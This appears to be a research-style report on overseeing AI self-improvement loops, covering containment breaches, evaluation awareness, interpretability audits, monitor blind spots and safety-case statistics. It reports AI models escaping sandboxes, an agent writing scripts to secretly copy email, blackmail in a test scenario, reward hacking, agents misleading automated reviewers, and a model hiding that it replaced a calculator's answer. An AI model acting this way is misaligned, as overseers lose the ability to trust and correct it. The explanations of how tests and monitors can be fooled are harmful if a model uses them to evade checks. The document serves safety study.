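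On September 20, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run. California's attorney general says in a lawsuit that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours until people intervened. No court has tested this claim, though TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that a kill switch failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI made after July were insufficient. If the lawsuit is right, OpenAI detected the problem much faster than before but still needed people to stop the run.

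OpenAI ended its second pause after 11 days, resuming reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the previously unknown weaknesses they found. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

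The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks later. On October 22, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The public case for resuming therefore rests largely on OpenAI's own account.

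Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or affected them, during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the faulty tests back to April, so some may have gone unnoticed or undisclosed for about three months. Other laboratories have had similar trouble. Researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model reported unauthorised attempts at cryptocurrency mining in December 2025.

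On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. The company suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions, a change meant to make them safer.

Nobody outside the companies knows how complete this record is. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these were successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. The company says that every large developer faces these risks and that it now has a 24-hour response system. It is also giving four outside organisations access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, although it can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

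The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents per day in the 30 days to August 7, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. The Hugging Face break-in may have prompted more people to look for and report incidents, so the increase is weak evidence that models were behaving worse.

### Full automation or co-improvement

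Some researchers would accept much less human control in exchange for faster progress. They envision AI systems that learn from their own experience, designing and running experiments in fields such as medicine and materials science. They concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene and would need strong reasons to trust the systems.

Anthropic describes, without endorsing it, a best case for full automation in which only computing power limits the pace of AI development and the same skills speed up other sciences. The models might also solve alignment problems that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop if they can't. But Anthropic admits that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell this future from one in which misalignment compounds.

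The benefits outside the laboratory would also arrive more slowly than the research. Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, even with greater intelligence. Removing the last reviewers from AI development might save months on a new model while hardly changing when patients benefit from it.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers instead build AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and create benchmarks and training data for these skills. They call this co-improvement because people should also become better researchers. They expect it to be safer than full automation, and also faster because people and AI currently have different strengths.

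One objection to human-AI collaboration is that, by Amdahl's law, the steps people do limit how much AI can speed up the whole process. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, so the human partner will increasingly be the slow part. A company that keeps people involved in every step could lose ground to one that doesn't. Weston and Foerster offer no measurements to show that collaboration would stay faster.

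Their best reply is that although people slow the work down, they can also reduce how much of it is needed. In the earlier example, keeping people on 10% of the work gave a speedup of 6.9. Without people, the machines would do everything 20 times faster. But if they chose worse directions and had to do three times as much work, the speedup would be only 20/3, or about 6.7. On these numbers, keeping people is faster overall if the machines would otherwise do more than about 2.9 times as much work.

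Whether people save that much depends on how their research judgement compares with the models'. For now, AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, which fits the case for co-improvement. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, so this advantage may not last. Weston and Foerster accept that successful co-improvement would eventually produce a system that can improve itself. They focus mainly on how to get there and say less about what people should do afterwards.

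*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, also insists that people keep practical control over AI development. But Hyperdimensional, which published the essay, warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as a step towards losing that control. A rule broad enough to forbid Claude from fixing a crashed training job would give up much of the benefit of using AI in this work without addressing who decides what the next model is for.

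### Which research speeds up most

Lermen argues that automation will speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment, which aims to make systems pursue what their developers intend. A coding benchmark gives an agent a clear score to improve. On one benchmark, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has a comparable score for whether a model is honest or would accept correction, and researchers still disagree about what some of these properties mean.

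Alignment tests also become less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested, because a good result may partly reflect that awareness. Claude Mythos Preview's output mentioned being tested in only about 1% of transcripts, but a tool that reads activations found signs of this awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the associated internal state, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

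The danger is that automation may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose that, at the old pace, a certain level of capability and the methods for aligning systems at that level were both ten years away. If automation makes capability work ten times faster and alignment work twice as fast, the capabilities arrive after one year and the alignment methods after five. For the four years in between, the world would have systems that nobody knows how to align, even though both fields had sped up.

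Lermen overstates the contrast by claiming that models can't fake high performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR unable to measure the model's abilities reliably. Some alignment research can also be scored, as Anthropic's weak-supervisor project showed.

Weston and Foerster reply, more hopefully, that some harms happen because models aren't capable enough. For example, people can trick a model into breaking its rules partly because it doesn't detect the trick. Better capabilities could help prevent this, and a company could also assign more of its agents to alignment. But greater capability won't help if a model can identify the rule and is disposed to break it anyway.

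The difference matters because people who step back would rely on automated overseers instead, and building a trustworthy overseer is itself an alignment problem. If Lermen is right, people will therefore face pressure to stop reviewing well before they have a trustworthy replacement.

### Doubts about a runaway loop

Much of the urgency in this debate comes from the idea that AI development will feed on itself. Lermen illustrates this with a simple equation in which capability *C* grows in proportion to its current level:

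d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

The result is exponential growth, with capability doubling at regular intervals. The equation assumes that automated research can overcome limits such as slow experiments, scarce chips and ideas that get harder to find. If every doubling of capability also made further improvement twice as hard, the two effects would cancel out and capability would rise by the same amount each year.

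Lermen calculates that the effective computing available for AI already grows exponentially, doubling about every 3.7 months as computing power increases and methods become more efficient. The dispute is about whether automated research would make each doubling take less time than the last.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. On a simple reading, a 10% improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement of only 1% to 2%. Even if the loop repeated indefinitely, the total improvement would level off at about 11% to 12.5%. Naam still expects very rapid progress from other causes, and says he could be wrong.

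Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the arguments on this side. Naam points out that AI can still automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion from an economic model in which new ideas in AI research probably get harder to find.

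Naam also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September 2026. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which is the strongest challenge to his view so far. Naam and METR disagree partly because they had different data. As thezvi explains, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. The case for acceleration became much clearer once METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

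Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

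Sceptics have good reasons not to accept these figures as final. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the report shortly before a planned stock market listing at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. A story about AI that improves itself would help the sale. However, NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models. Critics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also writing in a personal capacity, questioned the study's rigour or argued that growing spending on computing power explains the progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for experiments and running agents.

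Even if METR's figure is exactly correct, Naam could still be right about the feedback, because a single doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised a more basic doubt in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), arguing that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training data. If that is still true, a loop could refine known methods for a long time without finding the new idea it needed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers the best reply. He notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one has since solved a famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. He expects AI research to follow, because there too great persistence yields many fairly easy improvements. But nobody can check whether a research direction is worth pursuing as well as a mathematician can check a proof.

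The case for review holds whichever side of this argument is right. OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face while people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. In the calculation about inherited faults, the risk over 20 generations is 33% whether they take two years or twenty, but slower development gives people more time to find and remove a fault.

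## Checking a model without relying on its own account

People can look for faults in a model without asking it about them, by watching what it does, reading its activations, comparing it with its predecessor, or having another AI system inspect its work. None of these checks is complete, and a model can undermine behavioural tests, the most common check, by recognising that it is being tested.

### Tests that a model can recognise

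A behavioural test puts a model in a situation and records what it does. It needs no access to the model's internals and can expose a fault that nobody can explain. But the result may not carry over to real use if the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, reported that a model's recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Newer measurements also cover awareness that the model doesn't mention, signs of which were found in 29% of Claude Mythos Preview's transcripts. According to Anthropic figures cited by the blog monkfrom.earth, test awareness appeared in 26% of problems on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations.

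*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change the test's result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant with access to a company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. In 180 runs the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions in its activations associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". After that, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

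Zero blackmail attempts in 180 runs was misleading evidence of safety, although it seemed strong. If the runs were independent, a true rate of 1.7% would have produced at least one attempt 95% of the time. More runs of the same test would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer. The 7% rate doesn't predict real behaviour either, because removing those directions may affect more than the model's awareness. In most of the altered runs, the model still declined, reasoning that blackmail was wrong.

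More realistic tests help somewhat. The same researchers scored Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested by how strongly its activations pointed towards the concepts "fictional" and "simulation". When they rewrote test prompts to resemble real use, the average score fell on all eleven sets of tests, though the drop was statistically clear on only eight. In a separate comparison, 12 of 16 evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions at Anthropic. The measure is crude, since an ordinary conversation about a novel could also score highly.

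### Audits with a planted fault

An investigator who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether the model is sound or the investigation failed. Researchers can test an alignment audit by training a fault into a model and asking investigators who don't know what the fault is to find it.

Marks and colleagues built a well-known model for this purpose. It learned that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and that it should exploit them without telling anyone. When asked for a banana bread recipe, it tends to add chocolate. An investigator has to discover both this behavior and the reason for it.

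Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents audit this model in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Agents with a tool that describes activations in words found the root cause of the model's fault more often than baseline agents did. They could succeed without seeing the training data that caused the fault, which is useful because a real investigator may not know which data to examine.

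Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, report success rates for a simpler kind of secret. They trained 20 copies of an open model, Qwen3-8B, each with one of five hidden words, such as "leaf" or "moon", that it was not to say. Half the copies learned to give clues, and the other half learned to refuse requests for the word. A second model tried to name the word from each copy's activations. It named the exact word 93% of the time while the cooperative copies were giving clues. It also did well when they wrote uninformative text, so it wasn't just solving the clues. It had more difficulty with the copies that refused.

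The tool's user in this study knew that there was a secret and that it was a single word. A person supervising a self-improvement loop does not know whether there is a secret or what form it would take. Faults that researchers create with narrow training may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one accidental fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it kept representing the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. The descriptions were very useful for finding the cause, but the researchers already knew that something was wrong.

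### Probes and models that describe activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, such as those recorded while a model lied and while it told the truth. Probes take little compute, but each one detects only what researchers have labelled and may rely on a feature that merely occurs alongside the state they care about. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified each model's hidden word almost perfectly, even when the model was discussing something unrelated. However, the probes were trained and tested on examples from the same 20 models, so they might have learned to recognise each model instead of its word.

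A supervisor often doesn't know what to label. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer open-ended questions about activations and tested them on four auditing tasks. A supervisor could ask such an oracle what a model is hiding without training a separate probe for every possible secret. But researchers need examples with known answers to train the oracle, and it may perform worse on activations unlike those examples.

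The tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, called a natural language autoencoder, avoids the need for known answers. One copy of the model receives an activation and describes it in words. A second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, which the researchers measure as

share recovered = 1 − (rebuilding error / error from always guessing the average activation)

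If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the pair's error is 3, the share recovered is 0.7. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions contain a good deal of information about the activations.

This score doesn't require every claim in the description to be true. For example, the tool might describe a text about a historical dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more reliable.

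The researchers also tested whether a description captured something the model was using. After Claude Opus 4.6 read a line of verse ending in "grab it", the description indicated that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

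### The Jacobian lens

The "global workspace" study, *Verbalizable Representations*, uses a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, to find the words that an activation tends to make a model output, now or later.

1. Measure. They calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones.
2. Average. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, which removes most of what is peculiar to any one text. The result is a single matrix, *J*, for that layer.
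3. Read. They multiply a new activation, *h*, by *J* and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into scores for words:

scores = *W* · norm(*Jh*)

Here norm rescales the numbers, and *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next words. The reading is the list of highest-scoring words.

The researchers check a reading by changing the activations behind it and seeing whether the model's answer changes too. As an invented example, suppose a layer has three units, the first representing soccer and the second rugby. When the model is asked to name a sport, the activations are 6, 2 and 5, so the reading puts "soccer" first. Swapping the first two numbers gives 2, 6 and 5. If the model's answer depends on what the reading shows, it should now be "rugby".

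Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in the actual experiment. Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers also split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest. Swapping the readable part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the rest, even though the rest made up about 93% of the representation's variance.

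The researchers call the readable part a workspace, after a theory of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when many processes can use it. The workspace matters to a supervisor because models also use it for some of their silent reasoning. In one audit, a faulty calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 a wrong answer, and the model reported the right one without mentioning that it had replaced the calculator's answer. The workspace reading contained "hiding" and "secret". In the model that exploited biases in reward models, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared even on questions such as 17 × 23, but never in a comparison model without the fault.

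A list of words is easy to misread, though. "Fake" appeared when a model recognised false search results and also when a model was about to invent a software bug, so the word alone doesn't show whether the model has noticed something fake or is about to produce it. The lens also splits ideas that have no single-word name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

Inspecting a model's workspace may miss habitual behaviour altogether. According to Anthropic, Claude lost more complex abilities when researchers blocked its workspace, but could still converse normally and recall simple facts. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might also bypass the workspace.

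The researchers also gave an investigating agent either the lens or the natural language autoencoder and asked it to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. The lens did about as well as the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on two. On a transcript about reward hacking, the lens scored 4.5 out of 10 and the autoencoder scored 10. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the answer key came from the earlier study of that tool.

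### Why a reading is not a self-report

A researcher can read a model's activations without asking it a question, even if training has taught it to deny having hidden goals. The model under examination doesn't choose the words of the reading, though the reading can look like a confession, especially when a language model writes it in full sentences. The reading can still be wrong because of an error by the tool or the person interpreting it.

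A model might still affect a reading by controlling its activations. So far, models do this badly. When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden idea appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial, even though the model copied the sentence perfectly. But the instruction named the idea, so this isn't a direct test of whether a model could hide a plan of its own.

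Training can change readings more effectively. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for a reflection. Words such as "honest" then became more common in its readings during uninterrupted tasks. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit that an earlier bug report was fabricated. Removing the new ethical content from its activations raised the score to 0.22, so the words reflected a real change in behaviour here. But a self-improvement loop that rewarded clean readings might learn to produce them without the better behaviour, as loops can with any other evaluator.

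### Comparing successive versions

Supervisors can also run the same tests or take the same readings on an old and a new version of a model to see what training changed. This is often easier than deciding whether one version is sound, because the comparison leaves out much of what the two versions share.

*Verbalizable Representations* compares four versions of a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The first was a clean baseline. The second had read invented documents describing ways to cheat. The third had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and the fourth had also received safety training. The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" in the readings at the start of each answer.

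These words were almost absent in the clean version. They were already common after training on the documents and before any reinforcement learning, so the documents had changed the model before it was rewarded for cheating. The words became more common after the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, but did not disappear. However, the researchers knew what kind of fault to look for when they chose the words, and they found no signal on requests unrelated to programming.

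Comparing models can also locate a change inside the network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compared models that reported their learned preferences accurately with models that didn't. Reporting relied most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

Most differences between versions of a model are not faults. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens found "dangerous" in the finished Claude model while the model was still processing the message, but not in the version before post-training. This change is desirable, and a supervisor who investigated every change of this size would waste a lot of time.

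If the improvement method itself has changed, comparing two finished models may not show whether the new method is better. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which the old and new methods run from the same point with equal budgets.

Comparing each version only with the one before it cannot reveal a fault that both share. Once Roesner and Kohno's agent had passed on its instruction to skip a security check, the next comparison would have shown no change. A supervisor therefore also needs to compare new versions with one from before the fault appeared.

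### AI systems that check and repair

Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents. This estimate covers only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't measure how often the reviewer would have raised a false alarm.

AI systems can also repair the faults that tests reveal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, excessive agreement with users and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, ran them for about 30 minutes each, and shared the results.

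Each problem had three to five benchmarks. On each one, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the old score and a perfect score it closed. The researchers combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60%. This makes it harder for a method to score well by improving results on only one benchmark.

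For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on larger models. The faults became less common but did not disappear. The agents could work only on problems that already had tests, so the study provides little evidence about faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.

The best agent methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems for which people submitted ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because people had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose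 the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved model scored 65% on an automated audit called Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Once a loop has used a test to improve a model, that test is no longer an independent check on the model. Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to guide its work, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the ten problems, where the researchers kept some tests back.

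Monitors also checked the agents and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In eight, it had tried to mislead the automated reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. The monitors could read the agents' chains of thought, where some stated these intentions openly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so an agent that tried harder might have escaped notice.

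### When the checker shares the blind spot

Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in that study, approved the code before each run and confirmed the suspected cheating afterwards. Because the same model did all three jobs, any form of cheating that it consistently fails to recognise would pass both checks.

Bersia and Gaintseva show that training a checker on the model it is supposed to check can make it worse at finding what that model hides. They trained some activation readers on an ordinary model and others on models that were hiding a word. Training a reader on a model that hides "moon" often made it worse, rather than better, at finding "moon". For the cooperative models trained only on the word game, a reader trained on the ordinary model identified the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for readers trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for readers trained on a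 model hiding the same word.

The word was still detectable in the failing readers' own activations, but it didn't appear in their answers. The readers may have learned to treat it as background because it was present throughout their training. In a self-improvement loop, retraining the reader after every update could therefore teach it to ignore faults that persist, even though the model's changing activations are a reason to retrain. A supervisor could keep an older reader alongside the new one and investigate when they disagree.

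Shared blind spots can be dangerous even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could produce convincing work with systematic errors that both people and agents miss. Developers would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. The risk is greatest for questions without clear tests, where somebody has to judge whether an argument is sound.

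Agreement between checkers can lead a supervisor to underestimate how many faults remain. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and two checkers each find 30, with 15 in common. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. The checkers have found 45 different faults between them, so the supervisor concludes that about 15 remain, when there are actually 55. The estimate leaves out 40 faults that neither checker can detect. It is correct for the other 60 because each checker finds half of them independently.

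Besides knowing what each check can miss, supervisors need to know which checks would stop working if the model didn't cooperate.

| Check | A failure it can miss | Does it depend on the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Misconduct that appears only when the model doesn't recognise a test | Yes: the model has to behave as it would in real use |
| Alignment audits | A natural fault unlike those that researchers have planted | Partly, depending on the investigators' tools |
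| Probes | A state that nobody has labelled | No, though training can change what they detect |
| Models that describe activations | A persistent fault that the reader has learned to ignore | Not on the examined model's, but the reader has to report what it detects |
| Jacobian lens | Habitual behaviour, or an idea with no single-word name | No, unless the model can control its activations |
| Comparison of versions | A fault that both versions share | Only if the tests or readings it compares do |
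| AI review of code and research | A mistake that the reviewer also fails to recognise | Not on the author's if the reviewer reads the work itself, but on the reviewer's |

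## What evidence would justify less supervision

Every check on a model can miss some kind of fault, so no single result will show that people can stop supervising a self-improvement loop. Developers can still hand over the work in parts. They need less evidence to let an agent run code in a sealed environment than to let it choose its successor's training data, which could do much more damage.

### Six permissions instead of one

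OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) already bases permission on where a model works, with three stages (sandboxed research, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders) and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A self-improvement loop also needs limits on what the system may change. Conditions marked "inference" in the last column below are based on known failures of such loops, not on a policy that a company has adopted.

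| Permission | What the developer should show first | Can people undo it? | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run code | The model's own attempts to break out fail, and people can stop it | Yes, unless it has affected outside systems | Adopted by OpenAI for frontier training |
| Choose experiments | Its choices beat people's on a random sample of decisions | Yes, apart from the time and computing power spent | Inference |
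| Change training data | Reviewers have examined the data, and the retrained model is as safe as both the last version and a much older one | Yes, if the old weights survive and no later model has learned from the new one | Data review is an OpenAI proposal, the comparison is inference |
| Change the evaluator | The new evaluator matches outside evidence better than the old one did | Yes, but people must recheck everything it accepted | Inference |
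| Train a successor | A written safety argument covers this particular run, and named people approve it | Yes, until the successor acts on outside systems or someone copies it | Proposed by OpenAI in September 2026, partly adopted by November |
| Release the successor | It behaves in limited use as it did in tests | A company can withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights | Safety review adopted by OpenAI, the comparison is inference |

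Karpathy's overnight agent has only the first two permissions, and a mistake there wastes a night of computing. The second condition requires a random sample because Anthropic's models did well at moments when a researcher had gone wrong but badly at other moments.

Evidence that an agent can safely hold each of two permissions separately does not justify granting both together. An agent that can change only the training data still has to satisfy an evaluator it cannot change. If it can change the evaluator too, it can add bad data and then alter the evaluator to accept the result.

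### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* clean trials is 5%. For small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 actions therefore takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no second failure.

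Even this would be weak assurance for a loop that takes many actions. If the agent takes 30,000 actions a day, as many as in the whole test, and fails once in every 10,000, it will fail about three times a day.

To expect no more than one failure a year at that pace, the developer would need to show a failure rate below about 1 in 11 million. That would require about 33 million trials without a failure, equal to three years of the agent's work. For any period of use, ruling out more than one expected failure requires three times as many failure-free trials as the number of actions the agent takes in that period. One failure a year may still be far too many if the failure is serious and nobody can undo it.

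### Changed models and repeated tests

The 3/*n* rule applies to a fixed model, but a self-improvement loop keeps changing its model. A developer who starts counting again after every update will need 30,000 trials each time. Pooling trials across updates requires fewer new trials, but the developer then has to assume that the updates have not changed the failure rate, which is what the trials are meant to check.

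Suppose a self-improvement loop produces 20 versions and each passes 1,500 trials without a failure. Pooling the 30,000 trials gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if the last update raised the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, the new version would still have a 22% chance of passing its own 1,500 trials, and the developer could release a model whose failure rate is ten times the pooled bound.

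Trials can also resemble each other too much. Test writers often make many variants of one scenario by changing names or file paths. If 30,000 trials come from 300 scenarios and the agent always treats the variants of a scenario alike, the developer really has 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. Partial similarity also hurts. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

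where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 100 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 trials are worth roughly 2,750, for a bound of about 1 in 900.

Test awareness is worse because it affects all the trials at once, so running more of them doesn't help.

### What a second layer can save

A developer can reduce the burden of evidence by adding a monitor that blocks bad actions before they take effect. If one in 100 of the model's attempted actions is harmful, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those, then one in 10,000 attempted actions is harmful and gets through. About 300 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that each rate is no higher than one in 100, though the developer's confidence that both hold is closer to 90%.

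The monitor is also much easier to test than the model. Researchers can plant 300 violations and count how many the monitor blocks, whereas violations are so rare that waiting for 300 to occur naturally would be impractical.

The benefit disappears if the two layers share blind spots. If the monitor misses half of the model's violations, one action in 200 is an undetected violation, 50 times the calculated rate. The planted violations therefore have to resemble what a capable model would try, and the best source of those may be another capable model. OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

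### From test results to a safety case

Trials alone can't tell a supervisor everything they need to know, such as whether the tests were realistic or whether anyone would respond to an alarm. A safety case combines trial results with evidence on such questions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. Anthropic has said that the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

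An argument for less supervision has to start by defining the system. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers draw a boundary around everything the designer is responsible for, then specify the conditions in which the system will work. Too tight a boundary leaves some risks out of the argument, and too wide a boundary makes the engineers answer for things they can't control. Long argues that applying this method to advanced AI quickly raises unsolved scientific questions.

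In a self-improvement loop, for example, it is hard to decide which systems a case for less supervision should cover. A case that covers only today's model leaves out the successor it is helping to train, while one that covers all successors includes systems that nobody can test because they do not exist yet. One workable compromise is to make the case for a single generation and let it expire when that generation has trained the next.

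*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, describes a safety case for a real deployment. His team identified nine pathways by which a misaligned model could cause serious harm. They then defended a few dozen small claims, such as that a particular monitor should catch a particular kind of behaviour, and wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining why the risk was low.

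Small claims are easier to check than a general claim that the model is safe, but they don't show that the list of pathways is complete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways the company's existing tests did not cover, and that the company discovered these failures only through limited internal use.

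### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

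The proposal is closer to a list of practices than a finished argument. Much of the detail comes from *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi). The table reconstructs the claims these practices could support, and the gaps in the last column are inferences.

| Claim | Evidence the developer would supply | What this leaves unproven |
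|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | Automated and manual review of the training data, and graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment | That reviewers and graders recognise every kind of cheating |
| The model behaves as intended | Alignment tests, worst-case stress tests, and limits on test awareness that block the run if the model exceeds them | That a model below the limit isn't recognising tests unnoticed |
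| The model can't escape | Attacks on the sandbox by saved copies of the model from earlier in training | That a later, more capable copy would fail too |
| Monitors will notice misconduct in time | Live monitoring, an alert to a person on call, an automatic pause, and transcripts that nobody can overwrite | That monitors catch new kinds of misconduct as well as known ones |
| The company will act on bad news | Written dissents, approval by senior leaders, the ability to roll back, and investigations after incidents | That the leaders will refuse approval when a refusal is expensive |

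The guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning only and not internal or external deployment, also keep automatic graders from seeing a model's chain of thought.

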